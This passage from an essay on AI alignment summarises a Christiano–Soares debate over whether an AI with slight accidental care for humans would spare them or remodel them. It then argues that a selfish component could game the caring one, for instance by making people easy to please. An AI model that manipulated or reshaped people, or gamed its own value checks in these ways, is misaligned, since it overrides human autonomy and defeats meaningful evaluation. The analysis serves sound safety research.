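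Nash's rule does not prevent this. If two plans are equally good for S, the rule picks the one K ranks higher, however small the difference. A component that valued a population it had remodelled at 1 and people as they are at 0.99 would remodel them, and a larger budget would only make this more certain. Strictly speaking, that component isn't K, which is by definition a preference for existing humans to fare well. Soares's objection is that a slight care that arose by accident in training would probably not be K either.

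Christiano replied that ordinary kindness isn't nearly so fragile. Most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. He thought the few utilitarians who might go ahead anyway were unusual. People who try to respect others' preferences usually also care about their autonomy, and an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what humans would want on reflection to learn that they don't want to be killed. He agreed that with a trillionth of the resources it could matter whether people survived only as stored copies, but he didn't think anyone had to die if the share was a billionth.

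Soares answered that he was less worried about help that people would hate than about help they would agree to one step at a time. Human preferences aren't very consistent, so people might approve every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Christiano thought this had moved away from the question of whether the AI would bring about something that people considered as bad as death.

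The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the view that an AI with accidental values would keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them. He put the probability of a drive concerned with existing agents arising accidentally at one in a thousand or more, and wasn't sure what he would finally conclude. He still doubted that such a drive would lead the AI to treat people as they would want on reflection. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that most ways for an AI to have slightly human-like preferences don't lead to a slightly nice future for humanity.

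I think Christiano is right that even a fairly unsophisticated care would rule out the worst outcomes if it responded to people's objections. But bargaining creates a difficulty that neither of them discussed. Among plans that K ranks equally, Nash's rule selects the one that takes the least from S, so S has a reason to look for plans that take little from it and that K mistakes for good ones. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes expected something like this, with crude simulated humans praising the AI all day. If K asked people only whether they were content, S could satisfy K by making them easy to please. K would have to judge a plan by what people think of it before the AI has changed them, using a model of the world that it shares with S.
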